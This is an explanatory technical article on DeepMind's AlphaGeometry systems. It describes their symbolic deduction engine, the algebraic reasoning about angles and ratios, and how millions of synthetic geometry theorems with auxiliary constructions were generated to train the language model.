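# AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry2: Synthetic Theorems, Language Models and What Still Came from People

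## What problem was AlphaGeometry built to solve?

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems of plane geometry, which deals with points, lines, triangles and circles on a flat surface. Its makers tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Trinh, Wu and colleagues described the first version, AG1, in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), published in *Nature* on 17 January of that year. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the second, AlphaGeometry2 or AG2, on 25 July 2024. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues gave the full account of AG2 in October 2025, in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Both versions combine a symbolic engine, a hand-built program that applies rules of geometry, with a language model, a neural network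 that learns to predict text.

An IMO paper has six problems worth seven points each, and typically two of the six are geometry. A geometry problem describes a figure in words, and the contestant must prove that something holds in every figure that fits the description. Problem 1 of 2008 is a typical example. It starts with an acute triangle ABC and its orthocentre H, the point where the three altitudes meet. The circle centred at the midpoint of BC and passing through H cuts the line BC at two points. Circles drawn the same way for the other two sides give four more points, and the task is to prove that all six lie on one circle. A careful drawing could make this believable for one triangle, but it wouldn't prove it for the others.

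A proof is a chain of statements, each of which follows from the given facts or from earlier statements by an accepted theorem. Custom partly determines how much a contestant may leave out. In the Lean community's *AlphaGeometry* (2024), a discussion among people who write computer-checked mathematics, the olympiad expert Joseph Myers recalled problem 2 of 2002. Contestants had to show that a point was the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle (the incentre), and those who didn't rule out an excentre, the centre of a circle touching the triangle from outside, got at most six of the seven points. Contestants can often omit other facts about position, such as two points being distinct, as obvious. AG1's proofs make each inference mechanically but leave out more of these facts. Mirek Olšák, who later joined the AG2 team, wrote in the same discussion that AG1, to Olšák's knowledge, takes them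 from a numerical drawing, so its proofs can't be carried over directly into fully formal mathematics.

### Auxiliary constructions

Much of the difficulty of olympiad geometry comes from objects that the problem never mentions. The standard simple example is the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles (Euclid's *Elements*, Book I, Proposition 5, also known as the *pons asinorum*).

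Let ABC be a triangle with AB = AC. We want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Three points and one equation give us little to work with, so we add a fourth point, D, at the midpoint of BC and join it to A. This makes two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD. The sides AB and AC are equal by assumption, BD and CD are equal because D is the midpoint, and AD belongs to both triangles. Two triangles with three pairs of equal sides are congruent, meaning one is an exact copy of the other, possibly flipped over, so angle ABD equals angle ACD. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C of the original triangle.

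The point D is an auxiliary construction, meaning a point, line or circle that isn't in the problem but is added to make a proof possible. Trinh and colleagues use this triangle to introduce AG1, but the example is simplified for teaching. *Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which describes a rebuilt version of AG1's engine, lists the isosceles theorem among the engine's rules, and Newclid's documentation traces that rule to the original AG1. AG1's engine could therefore prove the result in one step, without D. Whether a problem needs an extra point depends on which rules are already available.

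Only a finite number of facts can be derived about the points already in a figure. A statement that two angles are equal names eight points, two for each of the four lines involved, so a figure with *n* points allows at most *n*⁸ such statements. That is 6,561 for a bare triangle and 100 million for ten points, which is a lot for a person, but a computer can manage it by looking only where its rules apply. A program can therefore apply its rules until they produce no new statements. If the conclusion has not been derived by then, the rules cannot prove it from these points.

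There is no such limit on the number of auxiliary points that can be added. The plane has infinitely many points, and keeping to natural choices (midpoints, reflections, feet of perpendiculars, centres of circles) still leaves many options, because every new point creates new pairs and triples to build on. Adding the midpoints of a triangle's sides takes it from three points to six, which form fifteen pairs. Trinh and colleagues describe the branching factor as infinite. They treat auxiliary construction as geometry's version of a problem found throughout theorem proving, where a proof may need a term that does not appear in the statement and that no rule will produce.

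The hard part of a geometry problem can be choosing which extra points to add, rather than the deduction that follows. AG1 failed on Problem 2 of the 2019 IMO, but Sicca and colleagues report that the same engine produced a proof once people supplied three points by hand.

### Proof with and without coordinates

Programs that prove geometry theorems also date from 1959, and they have followed two routes. One replaces the figure with equations. With B at (0, 0), C at (*c*, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*), the assumption AB = AC becomes *x*² + *y*² = (*x* − *c*)² + *y*², which simplifies to *c*(2*x* − *c*) = 0. Equal angles at B and C have equal tangents, so the conclusion becomes *y*/*x* = *y*/(*c* − *x*), or *y*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0. Multiplying the left side of the conclusion by *c* gives −*y* times the left side of the assumption, so the conclusion holds whenever *c* is not zero, that is, whenever B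 and C are different points. This proof doesn't use the midpoint. Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, and the method of Gröbner bases carry out this kind of elimination on large systems of polynomials. In theory, Wu's method can decide any geometric statement that consists of equalities. In practice, the polynomials can grow until the program runs out of time or memory; Trinh and colleagues allowed these methods 48 hours per problem. The output also doesn't read like a proof. Evan Chen, a former IMO gold medallist who evaluated some of AG1's solutions, described what such a program might produce as "pages and pages of tedious algebra calculation".

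The other route is to reason about the figure directly. The program has a list of rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", for example that two angles standing on the same arc of a circle are equal, and it searches for a chain of such steps from the premises to the conclusion. The deductive database that Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000 works like this, and AG1's engine extends it. The proofs are readable because they use the same theorems as students do. However, the program isn't guaranteed to find a proof, and this method has usually been the weaker of the two. Auxiliary constructions also become a bottleneck, since somebody has to tell the program which points to try. Chou and colleagues wrote 18 hints for this, alongside 75 rules of deduction. One hint is to extend AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA when the segments OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. Such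 hints can cover only the part of human experience that fits into a fixed template, and AG1's language model is meant to replace them.

AG1 belongs to this second tradition by choice. Trinh and colleagues regard the algebraic branch as largely solved and of no interest to AI research, which in their view aims for a more human-like and general-purpose way of proving things. That preference is defensible, but it affects what makes the problem hard. The endless choice of extra points is a difficulty of proof without coordinates, and someone who only wanted to know whether a theorem is true could often avoid it, as human contestants sometimes do. Chervonyi and colleagues remark that many contestants reliably solve even very hard geometry problems with complex numbers or trigonometry.

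The word *synthetic* has two meanings here. In mathematics, *synthetic geometry* means proof without coordinates. In machine learning, *synthetic data* means training examples generated by a program rather than by people. AlphaGeometry was trained on synthetic theorems, each a statement and its proof, both generated by a program, and it writes proofs that are synthetic in the mathematical sense.

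### The shortage of data

A language model might learn which points to add from worked solutions, as students do. This approach had already worked fairly well outside geometry. GPT-f, a language model for theorem proving from 2020, and its successors learned from proofs that people had written in formal languages, which let a computer check every step (the best known is Lean). These models went on to solve some olympiad problems in algebra and number theory.

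Olympiad geometry has plenty of human solutions, but they are in prose, and hardly anyone had put them into Lean. In May 2024, some months after AG1 came out, Murphy, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry*, presented a dataset that included the 48 theorems of Euclid's first book with their proofs in Lean. This was respectable work, but 48 proofs make a tiny training set. Myers reported in the Lean community discussion that it had taken 200 separate contributions to Lean's mathematical library to build what a single IMO geometry problem required. Most of the formal proof itself then dealt with conditions such as points being distinct or lines not being parallel. The library still had gaps when Google DeepMind developed AlphaProof, its general system for formal mathematics. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025),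 missing material such as incircles made it impractical even to state many olympiad geometry questions, and the team used AG2 for the geometry problem of the 2024 contest.

Researchers disagree about why the shortage exists. Trinh and colleagues attribute it to translation difficulties unique to geometry. Myers thought they exaggerated, and that fewer people had formalised olympiad geometry because it is a large body of knowledge outside mainstream university mathematics, not because it is peculiarly hard to formalise. The shortage would be easier to fix if it came from neglect, but on either account there was very little to train on in 2024. Specialised geometry languages are far simpler to write in than Lean, but they did not solve the problem because they cannot express the many human proofs that use outside tools such as complex numbers.

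Trinh and colleagues did without the human proofs. They had a program draw random figures, derive what follows from them, and turn the results into about 100 million theorems with proofs, and they trained a language model only on these. Their paper's title describes this as "without human demonstrations". In the body, they apply the phrase to the extra points in particular, writing that a neural network trained on such data "learns to perform auxiliary constructions from scratch without human demonstrations". In the conclusion, they write that the method avoids "human-annotated proof examples and human-curated problem statements".

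"Without human demonstrations" is a claim about training data. A human demonstration is a proof written by a person that a model learns from. AG1's model saw none, and its makers did not create training problems by varying human ones. The phrase does not cover the rules of deduction or the kinds of construction used in the random figures, all of which people wrote. Trinh and colleagues do not make the much larger claim that AG1 works without human knowledge.

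### The domain language

People also designed the language in which AlphaGeometry receives its problems and writes its proofs. It descends from a line of older geometry programs, among them one called JGEX, and it is small. AG1's version has nine predicates, which are words that state a relation between points. Four of them are enough to give the flavour:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cong a b c d` | segment AB is as long as segment CD |
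| `coll a b c` | A, B and C lie on one line |
| `cyclic a b c d` | A, B, C and D lie on one circle |
| `eqangle a b c d e f g h` | the angle from AB to CD equals the angle from EF to GH |

Chervonyi and colleagues write the isosceles problem on a single line, with the premises `triangle a b c; a b = a c` first, then a question mark, then the goal `eqangle b a b c c b c a`. The goal compares the angle from BA to BC with the angle from CB to CA. The order changes between the two halves because the angles are directed, meaning that clockwise and anticlockwise turns count as different. At B the turn is from the equal side to the base, and at C it is from the base to the equal side. The midpoint D needs two predicates, `coll d b c` to place it on BC and `cong d b d c` to make it equally distant from B and C. Everything in the proof that goes beyond the original triangle depends on those two facts.

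Putting a problem into this form, called formalisation, takes judgement. Trieu Trinh, the first author, translated AG1's test problems by hand. He split Problem 1 of 2008, which concerns six points on a circle, into two problems about four points each, and a person still has to see that together they settle the original. The language cannot express that one angle is smaller than another, so the 2002 translation omitted the condition on which contestants could lose a point and required only a proof that the point was an incentre or an excentre. Some problems cannot be translated at all. Trinh and colleagues estimate that AG1's language covers 75% of IMO geometry problems, excluding combinatorial ones; Chervonyi and colleagues put the figure at 66% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. They call the need for manual translation a major weakness of AlphaGeometry and similar systems.

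Once a problem is in the domain language, the engine derives everything it can from the premises. If the goal is not among the results, the language model takes the problem as a string of text and continues it with one new construction, such as the midpoint of BC. The engine then runs again on the larger figure, and the two alternate until the engine derives the goal or the search reaches its limit. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* explains that the work is split because exhaustive deduction becomes impractical once extra points are allowed, while language models sometimes reach conclusions that do not follow. A poor suggestion from the model wastes computing time but does not add a false step to the proof, because the engine carries out all the deduction.

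## How does the symbolic engine prove things?

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, DDAR, has two parts. The deductive database (DD) applies if-then rules of geometry, and algebraic reasoning (AR) solves linear equations about angles, ratios and distances. AG1 and AG2 use different versions, DDAR1 and DDAR2. Neither version was trained on data, and they can prove roughly the same things, but at very different speeds.

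### The deductive database

Trinh and colleagues took the rules for DD from Chou, Gao and Zhang's *A Deductive Database Approach to Automated Geometry Theorem Proving and Discovering* (2000). Here are four, in the notation that Sicca and colleagues used when they rebuilt AG1's engine:

| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| `midp e a b, midp f a c => para e f b c` | The line through the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side |
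| `cong o a o b, ncoll o a b => eqangle o a a b a b o b` | A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles |
| `cyclic a b p q => eqangle p a p b q a q b` | If A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angle from PA to PB equals the angle from QA to QB |
| `eqangle p a p b q a q b, ncoll p q a b => cyclic a b p q` | The converse: if those two angles are equal, the four points lie on a circle |

The condition `ncoll` means that the points do not all lie on one line.

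To apply the third rule, the engine finds four points already known to lie on one circle, substitutes them for A, B, P and Q, and adds the resulting equality of angles to its set of facts. It does this for every rule and every set of points that fits, and repeats the pass until it finds no new facts. The resulting set of facts is the deduction closure, which Chou, Gao and Zhang call the fixpoint.

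The goal plays almost no part in the engine's deductions, except that the engine stops early if it proves the goal. On 160 test figures, Chou, Gao and Zhang's program found most of the well-known properties, and often some unexpected ones that they thought might be new.

Storing these facts is difficult because the same fact can be written in many ways. The statement `cyclic a b c d` stays true in any of the 24 orders of its letters. Ten points on one circle contain 210 groups of four, so a full list would have 5,040 entries. Chou, Gao and Zhang organised their database to avoid such repetition and report that this could make it a hundred times smaller. DDAR1 avoids it with a graph in which the circle is one node linked to its ten points. Equal segments also share a node, so AB = CD and CD = EF give AB = EF without a separate rule. The graph made some of the original rules unnecessary. Crisostomo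 counts 43 rules in AG1, down from about 70, in *A Look into AlphaGeometry*, a mathematics thesis from the University of Bologna.

The written list is incomplete, however. Sicca and colleagues found further inferences built into AG1's code, such as the step from "these lines are perpendicular" to "they form an angle of 90°", which people usually skip too. Trinh and colleagues write that when the program prints a proof, it spells out the rules absorbed by the graph, but Sicca and colleagues found printed steps with no justification. Missing justifications make a proof harder to check, though they don't make its steps wrong.

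DDAR1 lacked some simple facts. It had no rule that if O is the centre of the circle through A, B and C, and D also lies on that circle, then OD = OA. This mattered for Problem 1 of 2008, which is about six points on a circle. Sicca and colleagues supplied four extra points by hand, but with the original rules the engine still reached its closure without a proof. It succeeded once they added two elementary rules about the centres of circles. They had also tried adding six larger theorems, including those of Pappus and Simson. These shortened some proofs but did not help the engine solve any of the problems it had failed on in AG1's test set. A plausible explanation is that the engine can often rebuild a large theorem from small facts but has no way to make up for a small fact that is missing.

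### Angles as linear equations

Olympiad proofs are full of "angle chasing", which means adding and subtracting known angles to find the one needed. A rule can describe one pattern of addition, but there are infinitely many patterns. Trinh and colleagues therefore added AR, which extends a method from the earlier program GeoLogic.

Each line gets one variable, its direction. We write d(AB) for the angle from the horizontal to the line AB. A line has no front or back, so 30° and 210° are the same direction, and AR ignores multiples of 180°. The angle from AB to CD is then d(CD) − d(AB), and facts about angles turn into linear equations:

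| Fact | Equation |
|---|---|
| AB is parallel to CD | d(CD) = d(AB) |
| AB is perpendicular to CD | d(CD) = d(AB) + 90° |
| The angle from AB to CD equals the angle from EF to GH | d(CD) − d(AB) = d(GH) − d(EF) |

Take a triangle ABC with two of its altitudes, BE and CF, where E lies on AC and F lies on AB. Since BE ⊥ AC and CF ⊥ AB, we have

d(BE) = d(AC) + 90°

d(CF) = d(AB) + 90°

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the right angles:

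d(BE) − d(CF) = d(AC) − d(AB)

The left side is the angle from CF to BE, and the right side is the angle from AB to AC, so the two altitudes meet at the same angle as the two sides. For example, if AB is horizontal and AC rises at 60°, then BE has direction 150° and CF has direction 90°, which also differ by 60°.

AR does this for the whole figure at once. It puts the equations into a matrix with a row for each equation and a column for each variable, and then runs Gaussian elimination, the systematic version of adding and subtracting equations to remove unknowns. At the end, some of the variables are written in terms of the others. Trinh and colleagues give an example with five quantities and three equations:

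a − b = b − c

d − c = a − d

b − c = c − e

Elimination turns these into a = 1.5d − 0.5e, b = d and c = 0.5d + 0.5e. The equality b = d was not among the three inputs. Comparing expressions gives other equalities. For example, a − d equals c − e because both come to 0.5d − 0.5e. AR searches all combinations of variables for such equalities and passes them on as new facts.

That search can be done with less computation. Duan, Liang and colleagues built their own engine on the same plan as DDAR1 in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025). They note that a − b = c − d is equivalent to a + d = b + c. Because the order of a sum doesn't matter, there are half as many sums to compare as differences.

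### Ratios and distances

An equality of ratios such as AB/CD = EF/GH isn't linear, but taking logarithms makes it so:

log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH

With the logarithm of each length as a variable, AR can handle ratios in the same way as angles.

Logarithms turn products into sums, but they don't help when lengths are added, as in AB + BC = AC. AG1 therefore uses another kind of variable for distances, the position of a given point on a given line. The length AB is the difference between the positions of A and B, so AB + BC = AC holds automatically when B lies between A and C. In practice this part contributed little. Sicca and colleagues found that AG1's table of lengths held only simple equalities, and they merged it into the table of ratios without harm.

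No equation in AR contains both an angle and a length. The rules of the deductive database connect angles and lengths. The isosceles rule derives two equal angles from two equal lengths, and the rules for similar triangles derive equal ratios of lengths from equal angles.

AG1's engine cannot use Pythagoras' theorem, because a² + b² = c² isn't linear in either the lengths or their logarithms. Sicca and colleagues found this gap strange, since any human contestant at this level would know the theorem, and they wrote special code to include it in their own version.

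### How the two parts work together

DD and AR alternate. If DD finds that AB is parallel to CD, AR adds a row that sets their directions equal. If elimination then shows that two angles are equal, DD matches that fact against its rules. According to Trinh and colleagues, the alternation usually ends within seconds, or at most a few minutes, on ordinary processors.

We can follow the exchange by continuing with the two altitudes, BE and CF, which cross at H. We want to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC, which means that all three altitudes pass through H.

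1. AR finds that the angle from EB to EC and the angle from FB to FC are both 90°. By the converse circle rule, B, C, E and F lie on a circle.
2. The angle from EA to EH and the angle from FA to FH are also both 90°, so A, E, F and H lie on a second circle.
3. DD applies the circle rule to the first circle and finds that the angle from FE to FB equals the angle from CE to CB. Since FB is the line AB and CE is the line AC, AR receives the equation d(AB) − d(EF) = d(BC) − d(AC).
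4. On the second circle, the angle from AH to AE equals the angle from FH to FE. This gives d(AC) − d(AH) = d(EF) − d(CF).
5. AR eliminates d(EF) from the last two equations, which leaves d(AH) = d(BC) + d(CF) − d(AB). The altitude CF gave d(CF) = d(AB) + 90° at the start, so d(AH) = d(BC) + 90°, and AH is perpendicular to BC.

This proof needs both parts. AR has no variables for circles, so it could not have reached steps 3 and 4 alone. The circle rules supplied the equations but cannot combine them.

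### What the engine takes from a drawing

The converse circle rule applies only if the four points are not all on one line. The program checks conditions of this kind numerically instead of proving them. Other examples are whether two points are distinct, whether two lines are not parallel and whether two points are on the same side of a third point. Before the engine starts, the program gives every point coordinates that satisfy the premises, in effect drawing one example of the figure, and it uses this drawing for the checks.

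The engine must derive equalities, even when they appear to hold in the drawing. For example, it needs a derivation to establish that three points lie on a line, because they may line up in one drawing by accident. It treats distinct points differently because two points that are clearly apart stay apart when the figure changes slightly.

The engine also uses the drawing to determine the orientation of triangles. In the isosceles example with the midpoint D, triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides but are mirror images, so if the corners of one run clockwise in that order, the corners of the other run anticlockwise. Because DDAR's angles are directed, the rules for congruent triangles must distinguish these cases. AG1 checked orientation inside its matching code and did not record the check in the proof. AG2 writes it out as `sameclock`, which means that two triangles have the same orientation.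 It also writes out `noverlap` for two distinct points and `lessthan` for one segment shorter than another.

A numerical check also matters for division. If 2x = 2y for two directions, then x and y may be equal or may differ by 90°, because AR ignores multiples of 180°. A numerical check can rule out the wrong case, and Trinh and colleagues write that their environment verifies each proof step numerically as well as logically.

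A drawing shows only one figure, though, so the proof can depend on which figure is drawn. When Sicca and colleagues ran DDAR1 repeatedly on the same problems, the proofs changed, although Trinh and colleagues describe DD and AR as deterministic processes that depend only on the premises. Sicca and colleagues traced the changes to the random choice of coordinates, which can flip the orientation of a triangle.

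In AG1's published proof of Problem 2 of 2009, one auxiliary point is an intersection of two circles. Two circles can cross at two points, and the program used one without specifying which. Sicca and colleagues show that two steps of the proof are false for the other point. This doesn't undermine the theorem, since a proof can use any auxiliary point, but the choice should be stated in the proof.

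It is more serious when the missing information belongs to the problem. Problem 3 of 2021 concerns a point D inside a triangle. AG1's language can't express "inside", and if D is outside, the conclusion is false even though every premise that the engine receives still holds. AG1's program deals with this by testing the goal on its drawing and redrawing until the goal comes out true. (If the goal is never true, this loop can run forever, so Newclid gives up after 10,000 attempts.)

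A proof can rely on checks of the drawing as well as on the premises, and those checks may come out differently when D is outside. Sicca and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that the problem is undecidable for the engine because a proof from these premises would also prove the false case. AG2 relies on such checks too, and Duan and colleagues report that it solved every problem in AG1's test set, which includes this one. An AlphaGeometry proof therefore establishes its conclusion only for figures that agree with the drawing on the conditions checked.

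### DDAR2: the same reasoning, faster

DDAR1 spends much of its time looking for places where a rule applies. For similar triangles, Chervonyi and colleagues put the worst case at O(N⁸) for N points, so doubling the number of points could mean 256 times as much work. Checking whether the candidates meet all of a rule's conditions takes more time.

DDAR2 avoids most of this search by hashing, a standard programming method that files each item under a key computed from its content. Items with the same key end up in the same place, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair. DDAR2 goes through all sets of three points and files each triangle under its shape. When a shape comes up a second time, DDAR2 has found two similar triangles. A figure with 20 points has 1,140 sets of three, so comparing every pair would take almost 650,000 comparisons.

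DDAR2 finds circles in a similar way. For each segment AB and each other point X, it stores X under the two endpoints and the angle from XA to XB. In the altitude example, E and F are both stored under segment BC and the angle 90°, which immediately shows that B, C, E and F lie on one circle.

AR makes each key by using the equations proved so far to reduce an angle or length to a standard form, just as it reduced a − d and c − e to 0.5d − 0.5e. It doesn't measure the drawing. Two angles get the same key only if their equality follows from known facts, so a match is a valid step in a proof.

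Chervonyi and colleagues also shortened the rule list by dropping the explicit rules about angles and distances, because AR already covers them. One AG1 rule, for example, was that two lines meet at the same angle as two lines perpendicular to them, which we derived above by subtracting two equations. The team wrote dedicated search code for the remaining rules. They tried to keep the engine about as strong as before, and they describe the new version as only a little stronger.

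Chervonyi and colleagues also rewrote the core of the program, the Gaussian elimination, in C++, which usually runs much faster than the Python used in DDAR1. They timed both versions on 25 IMO problems that DDAR cannot solve without help, so that neither version could stop early by finding a proof. Over 50 runs on the same machine, DDAR1 took 1,179.57 seconds on average and DDAR2 took 3.447, making DDAR2 about 340 times as fast. They don't separate the effect of the new algorithm from that of C++.

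These times are probably totals for all 25 problems, which would mean about 47 seconds per problem for DDAR1 and 0.14 for DDAR2. This fits an independent measurement by Duan and colleagues, who timed DDAR1 on the 30 problems of AG1's original test set and got an average of 42.77 seconds. Their own engine took 1.75 seconds on the same machine.

Speed matters because the engine runs again after every point that the language model suggests, and it also generates the training data.

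### Two names for the same point

DDAR2 can work with two points that have different names but the same position, an important ability that DDAR1 lacked. DDAR1 rejected such points when it built the figure, and it had no rules for concluding that two points are the same.

Human solvers use this kind of argument regularly. Suppose that two lines *a* and *b* cross at X, and we want to show that X lies on a circle ω. Proving this directly may be hard. Chervonyi and colleagues describe a way round it in four steps:

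1. Add a new point X′ where the line *a* meets the circle ω. Nothing so far says that X′ is the same point as X.
2. Prove that X′ lies on *b*.
3. Both X and X′ now lie on *a* and on *b*. Two different lines cross only once, so X = X′.
4. Since X′ lies on ω, so does X.

(The second step in the published paper has X in place of X′, which must be a misprint, because X lies on *b* by definition. The caption to the paper's figure has it right.)

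The new problem can be much easier because X′ is on the circle from the start. Suppose *a* passes through a point A on ω, and let B be another point on the circle. The direction of X′A is known because it is the direction of *a*. The circle rule then relates the angle from X′A to X′B with other angles on the circle, which may give the direction of X′B. The engine cannot use the circle rule for X until it has proved that X is on the circle, which is what it is trying to prove.

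DDAR1 could not prove that two points constructed in different ways coincide. The solution to Problem 6 of 2011 in the official list of candidate problems uses this step. It introduces a new point K as the intersection of two other circles and then proves that K coincides with a point X already in the figure. The engine rebuilt by Sicca and colleagues could not carry out this step either, and it found no proof even when they tried many extra points. AG2's language has a predicate for coinciding points, `overlap`, and once DDAR2 has proved that two points overlap, it can use any fact about one for the other.

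### The engine cannot add a point

The rules in both versions of the engine apply only to existing points, so the language model has to supply every auxiliary point, including X′. Once X′ has been added, DDAR2 can complete the argument about X and X′.

The theorem about the altitudes can be stated with only four points: if BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB, then AH is perpendicular to BC. Without E and F, the proof above can't begin. Unless the triangle has a right angle, A, B, C and H don't lie on one circle, so the circle rules don't apply, and the two equations AR gets from the premises don't contain d(AH). Sicca and colleagues included the theorem itself among the six large rules they tried, which removes the need for E and F in this case.

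A faster engine only reaches the same closure sooner. DDAR1 proved 14 of AG1's 30 test problems on its own, and on the others it ran out of new facts before reaching the goal.

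## How were millions of theorems generated without human problems?

AG1's language model has to supply the points that the engine cannot add. To learn this, it needed many examples in which an extra point makes a proof possible, but hardly any existed in a form that a computer could read. Trinh and colleagues generated them with a program that starts with a random figure instead of a statement to prove. The program runs the engine to find out what is true of the figure, then picks statements from the results, so each statement comes with its proof.

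In the Lean community discussion, the researcher Jason Rute compared this with earlier work on integrals. Finding an integral can be very hard, but differentiation is routine. A program can generate a random function, differentiate it and use the derivative as an integration problem, with the original function as the answer.

### Random figures

The program builds each figure step by step from a fixed list of construction actions. One action puts a new point at the midpoint of a segment, another at the incentre of a triangle, and another anywhere on a given line. Some actions take a number, such as the size of the angle ABX when placing X. The program chooses among the possible actions uniformly at random.

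Each construction action places one new point relative to the existing ones, which keeps the figure consistent. Randomly generated statements about points could easily contradict each other, as AB ∥ CD and AB ⊥ CD do. In AG1, a new point has to meet at most two conditions, such as lying on a certain line and on a certain circle, because two are usually enough to fix its position.

Here is a recipe that the program could produce:

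1. Take a triangle ABC.
2. Construct H so that BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB.
3. Construct E where the line BH meets AC.
4. Construct F where the line CH meets AB.
5. Construct M, the midpoint of BC.

This is the figure with two altitudes from the previous section, plus the point M. Nobody has posed a problem about it yet.

Trinh and colleagues write that they used no premises from human-designed problem sets. Understanding AI correctly described the method as making problems from scratch out of random figures. Kahn (2024), in *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems*, wrongly wrote in *Fortune* that the team took olympiad questions and generated 100 million "similar, but not identical" examples. That would have been a much weaker achievement, because the model could then have done well by recognising variants of the problems in its test.

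AG2 also starts from random figures. Chervonyi and colleagues explain that this avoids contamination, where test problems or close variants of them appear in the training data, and lets the program reach theorems that people may never have considered. Most of AG1's synthetic theorems, for example, lack the symmetry common in human problems.

People still designed the generator. Junyan Xu pointed out in the Lean community discussion that existing IMO problems may have guided the design even though the model never saw them. Trinh and colleagues give this some support in the AG1 paper, where they describe their construction language as "sufficient to describe problems in IMO-AG-30", their test set. Using such a language is very different from training on variants of those problems, but it means the random figures contain the same kinds of objects as the test.

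### From a figure to its theorems

Next, the engine computes the deduction closure of the figure. For our recipe, the closure includes the facts that B, C, E and F lie on one circle, that A, E, H and F lie on another, that ME = MF, and that AH ⊥ BC. Any of these facts could become a theorem.

The engine records the earlier facts from which it derived each new fact. Traceback starts at one fact and follows these records back to the premises. The statements along the way form the proof, and the program drops any premises the proof doesn't use. It repeats this for each fact in the closure, so a single figure can yield many theorems.

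The engine can often derive the same fact in more than one way, so traceback must select one derivation. Suppose the engine has derived a = b, b = c and c = d for four lengths, and also a = d directly by another rule. Traceback could explain a = d with the first three equalities, but this might bring in points that have nothing to do with the theorem. AG1 stores the equalities as a network and takes the shortest path from a to d. For points on a common line or circle, finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so AG1 uses a quick approximation.

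Facts from algebraic reasoning need a separate traceback method because Gaussian elimination mixes many equations together. In the earlier example with five quantities, adding the first two equations, a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, gives 2d = 2b. Since b = d doesn't depend on the third equation, its proof shouldn't include that equation. AG1 treats this as an optimisation problem, searching for whole-number multiples of the input equations that add up to the target and trying to use as few as possible.

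AG1 also runs traceback on its proofs of real problems, and in one case this turned up something new. The translated version of Problem 1 of 2004 asks for a proof that a point P lies on the line BC, and one of its premises is that another point, O, is the midpoint of BC. Traceback from AG1's proof never reached that premise. P therefore lies on the line even when O is not the midpoint, which makes the theorem more general than the translated problem. (The original problem also requires P to be between B and C, and the general version does not guarantee this.)

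### Turning a given point into an auxiliary one

Up to this stage, the engine can prove every theorem from its premises without help. A model trained only on such examples would learn to imitate the engine, which already does that work reliably. The model needs to train on problems where a useful point is missing.

Trinh and colleagues obtain these by moving some of an example's points out of the problem statement and into the proof. The conclusion AH ⊥ BC mentions only A, B, C and H, and the construction of H refers only to A, B and C. We can therefore state the theorem without E or F, although the proof in the previous section uses both.

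| Points | Does the statement need them? | Does the proof use them? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, H | Yes | Yes | Keeps them in the problem |
| E, F | No | Yes | Moves them into the proof |
| M | No | No | Drops it |

Before the move, the problem includes E and F, and proving that AH ⊥ BC is routine for the engine. After the move, the problem is harder because the solver is given only a triangle ABC and a point H with BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB, and must still prove that AH ⊥ BC. The solution begins by constructing E where AC meets BH, and F where AB meets CH. The rest is the same as in the previous section, which uses the circle through B, C, E and F and the circle through A, E, H and F to prove that AH ⊥ BC.

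The engine can do every step except constructing E and F, so the model has to learn that step. The program turns the whole example into one string of text, with the premises first, then the conclusion, then the proof. A language model learns to continue text, so it learns to continue a problem of this kind by constructing a new point.

Trinh and colleagues use the term *dependency difference* for the part that moves from the premises into the proof. It is everything the proof depends on, except what the objects in the conclusion depend on. The program records both, so it can find the difference without anyone judging which points were clever.

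Whether a point counts as auxiliary depends on the order in which the program built the figure. Suppose it had first constructed E and F as the feet of the perpendiculars from B and C, and then H as the intersection of BE and CF. The figure and the proof would be the same, but H would be defined using E and F. Both points would therefore have to stay in the problem, and the example would contain no auxiliary point.

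The program placed E before there was a theorem to prove, and E later turned out to be useful. A synthetic proof therefore includes a useful point without explaining how anyone might think of adding it. The model has to learn this from patterns across millions of examples.

Earlier systems had also trained on machine-made proofs. The closest, according to Trinh and colleagues, was a 2021 system by Firoiu and colleagues that trained a neural network purely on synthetic data. Its generator worked forwards from premises but did not separate out auxiliary objects, so the system could not propose new ones. Other systems had produced synthetic proofs for fixed sets of problems that people had selected.

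### Removing points that the proof can do without

Traceback finds a short explanation for each step, but the whole proof can still be longer than necessary. The orthocentre proof above, for example, adds two points when one is enough.

Keep E and forget F. The triangles EAB and EHC both have a right angle at E. Since AB ⊥ CH and AE ⊥ HE, the angle at A in the first triangle equals the angle at H in the second. The triangles are therefore similar, which gives

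EB/EC = EA/EH

Triangles EBC and EAH also have right angles at E, and by this equation the sides next to those angles are in the same ratio, so these triangles are similar too. Rotating EBC by 90° about E and rescaling it gives EAH. The rotation takes the direction of BC to the direction of AH, so AH ⊥ BC. AG1 proves the theorem this way, using the foot of one altitude.

Trinh and colleagues found that many of their synthetic proofs contained auxiliary points that could be discarded entirely. A model that learned from these would also learn to suggest useless points. AG1's data generator therefore prunes each example by trial and error. It discards each possible subset of the auxiliary points, reruns the engine on what is left, and keeps the smallest version that still reaches the goal. In the orthocentre example it would discard either E or F. It could not discard both, because the engine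 gets nowhere with only A, B, C and H. (The diagram in the AG1 paper labels both feet as auxiliary, so it presumably shows the example before pruning.)

If an example still has auxiliary points after pruning, the engine could not prove it from the statement alone, because otherwise the program would have removed them all. Superfluous points also arise in the pipeline described in *GenesisGeo* (2025), which is similar to AG1's and includes a separate check to remove "fake auxiliary points".

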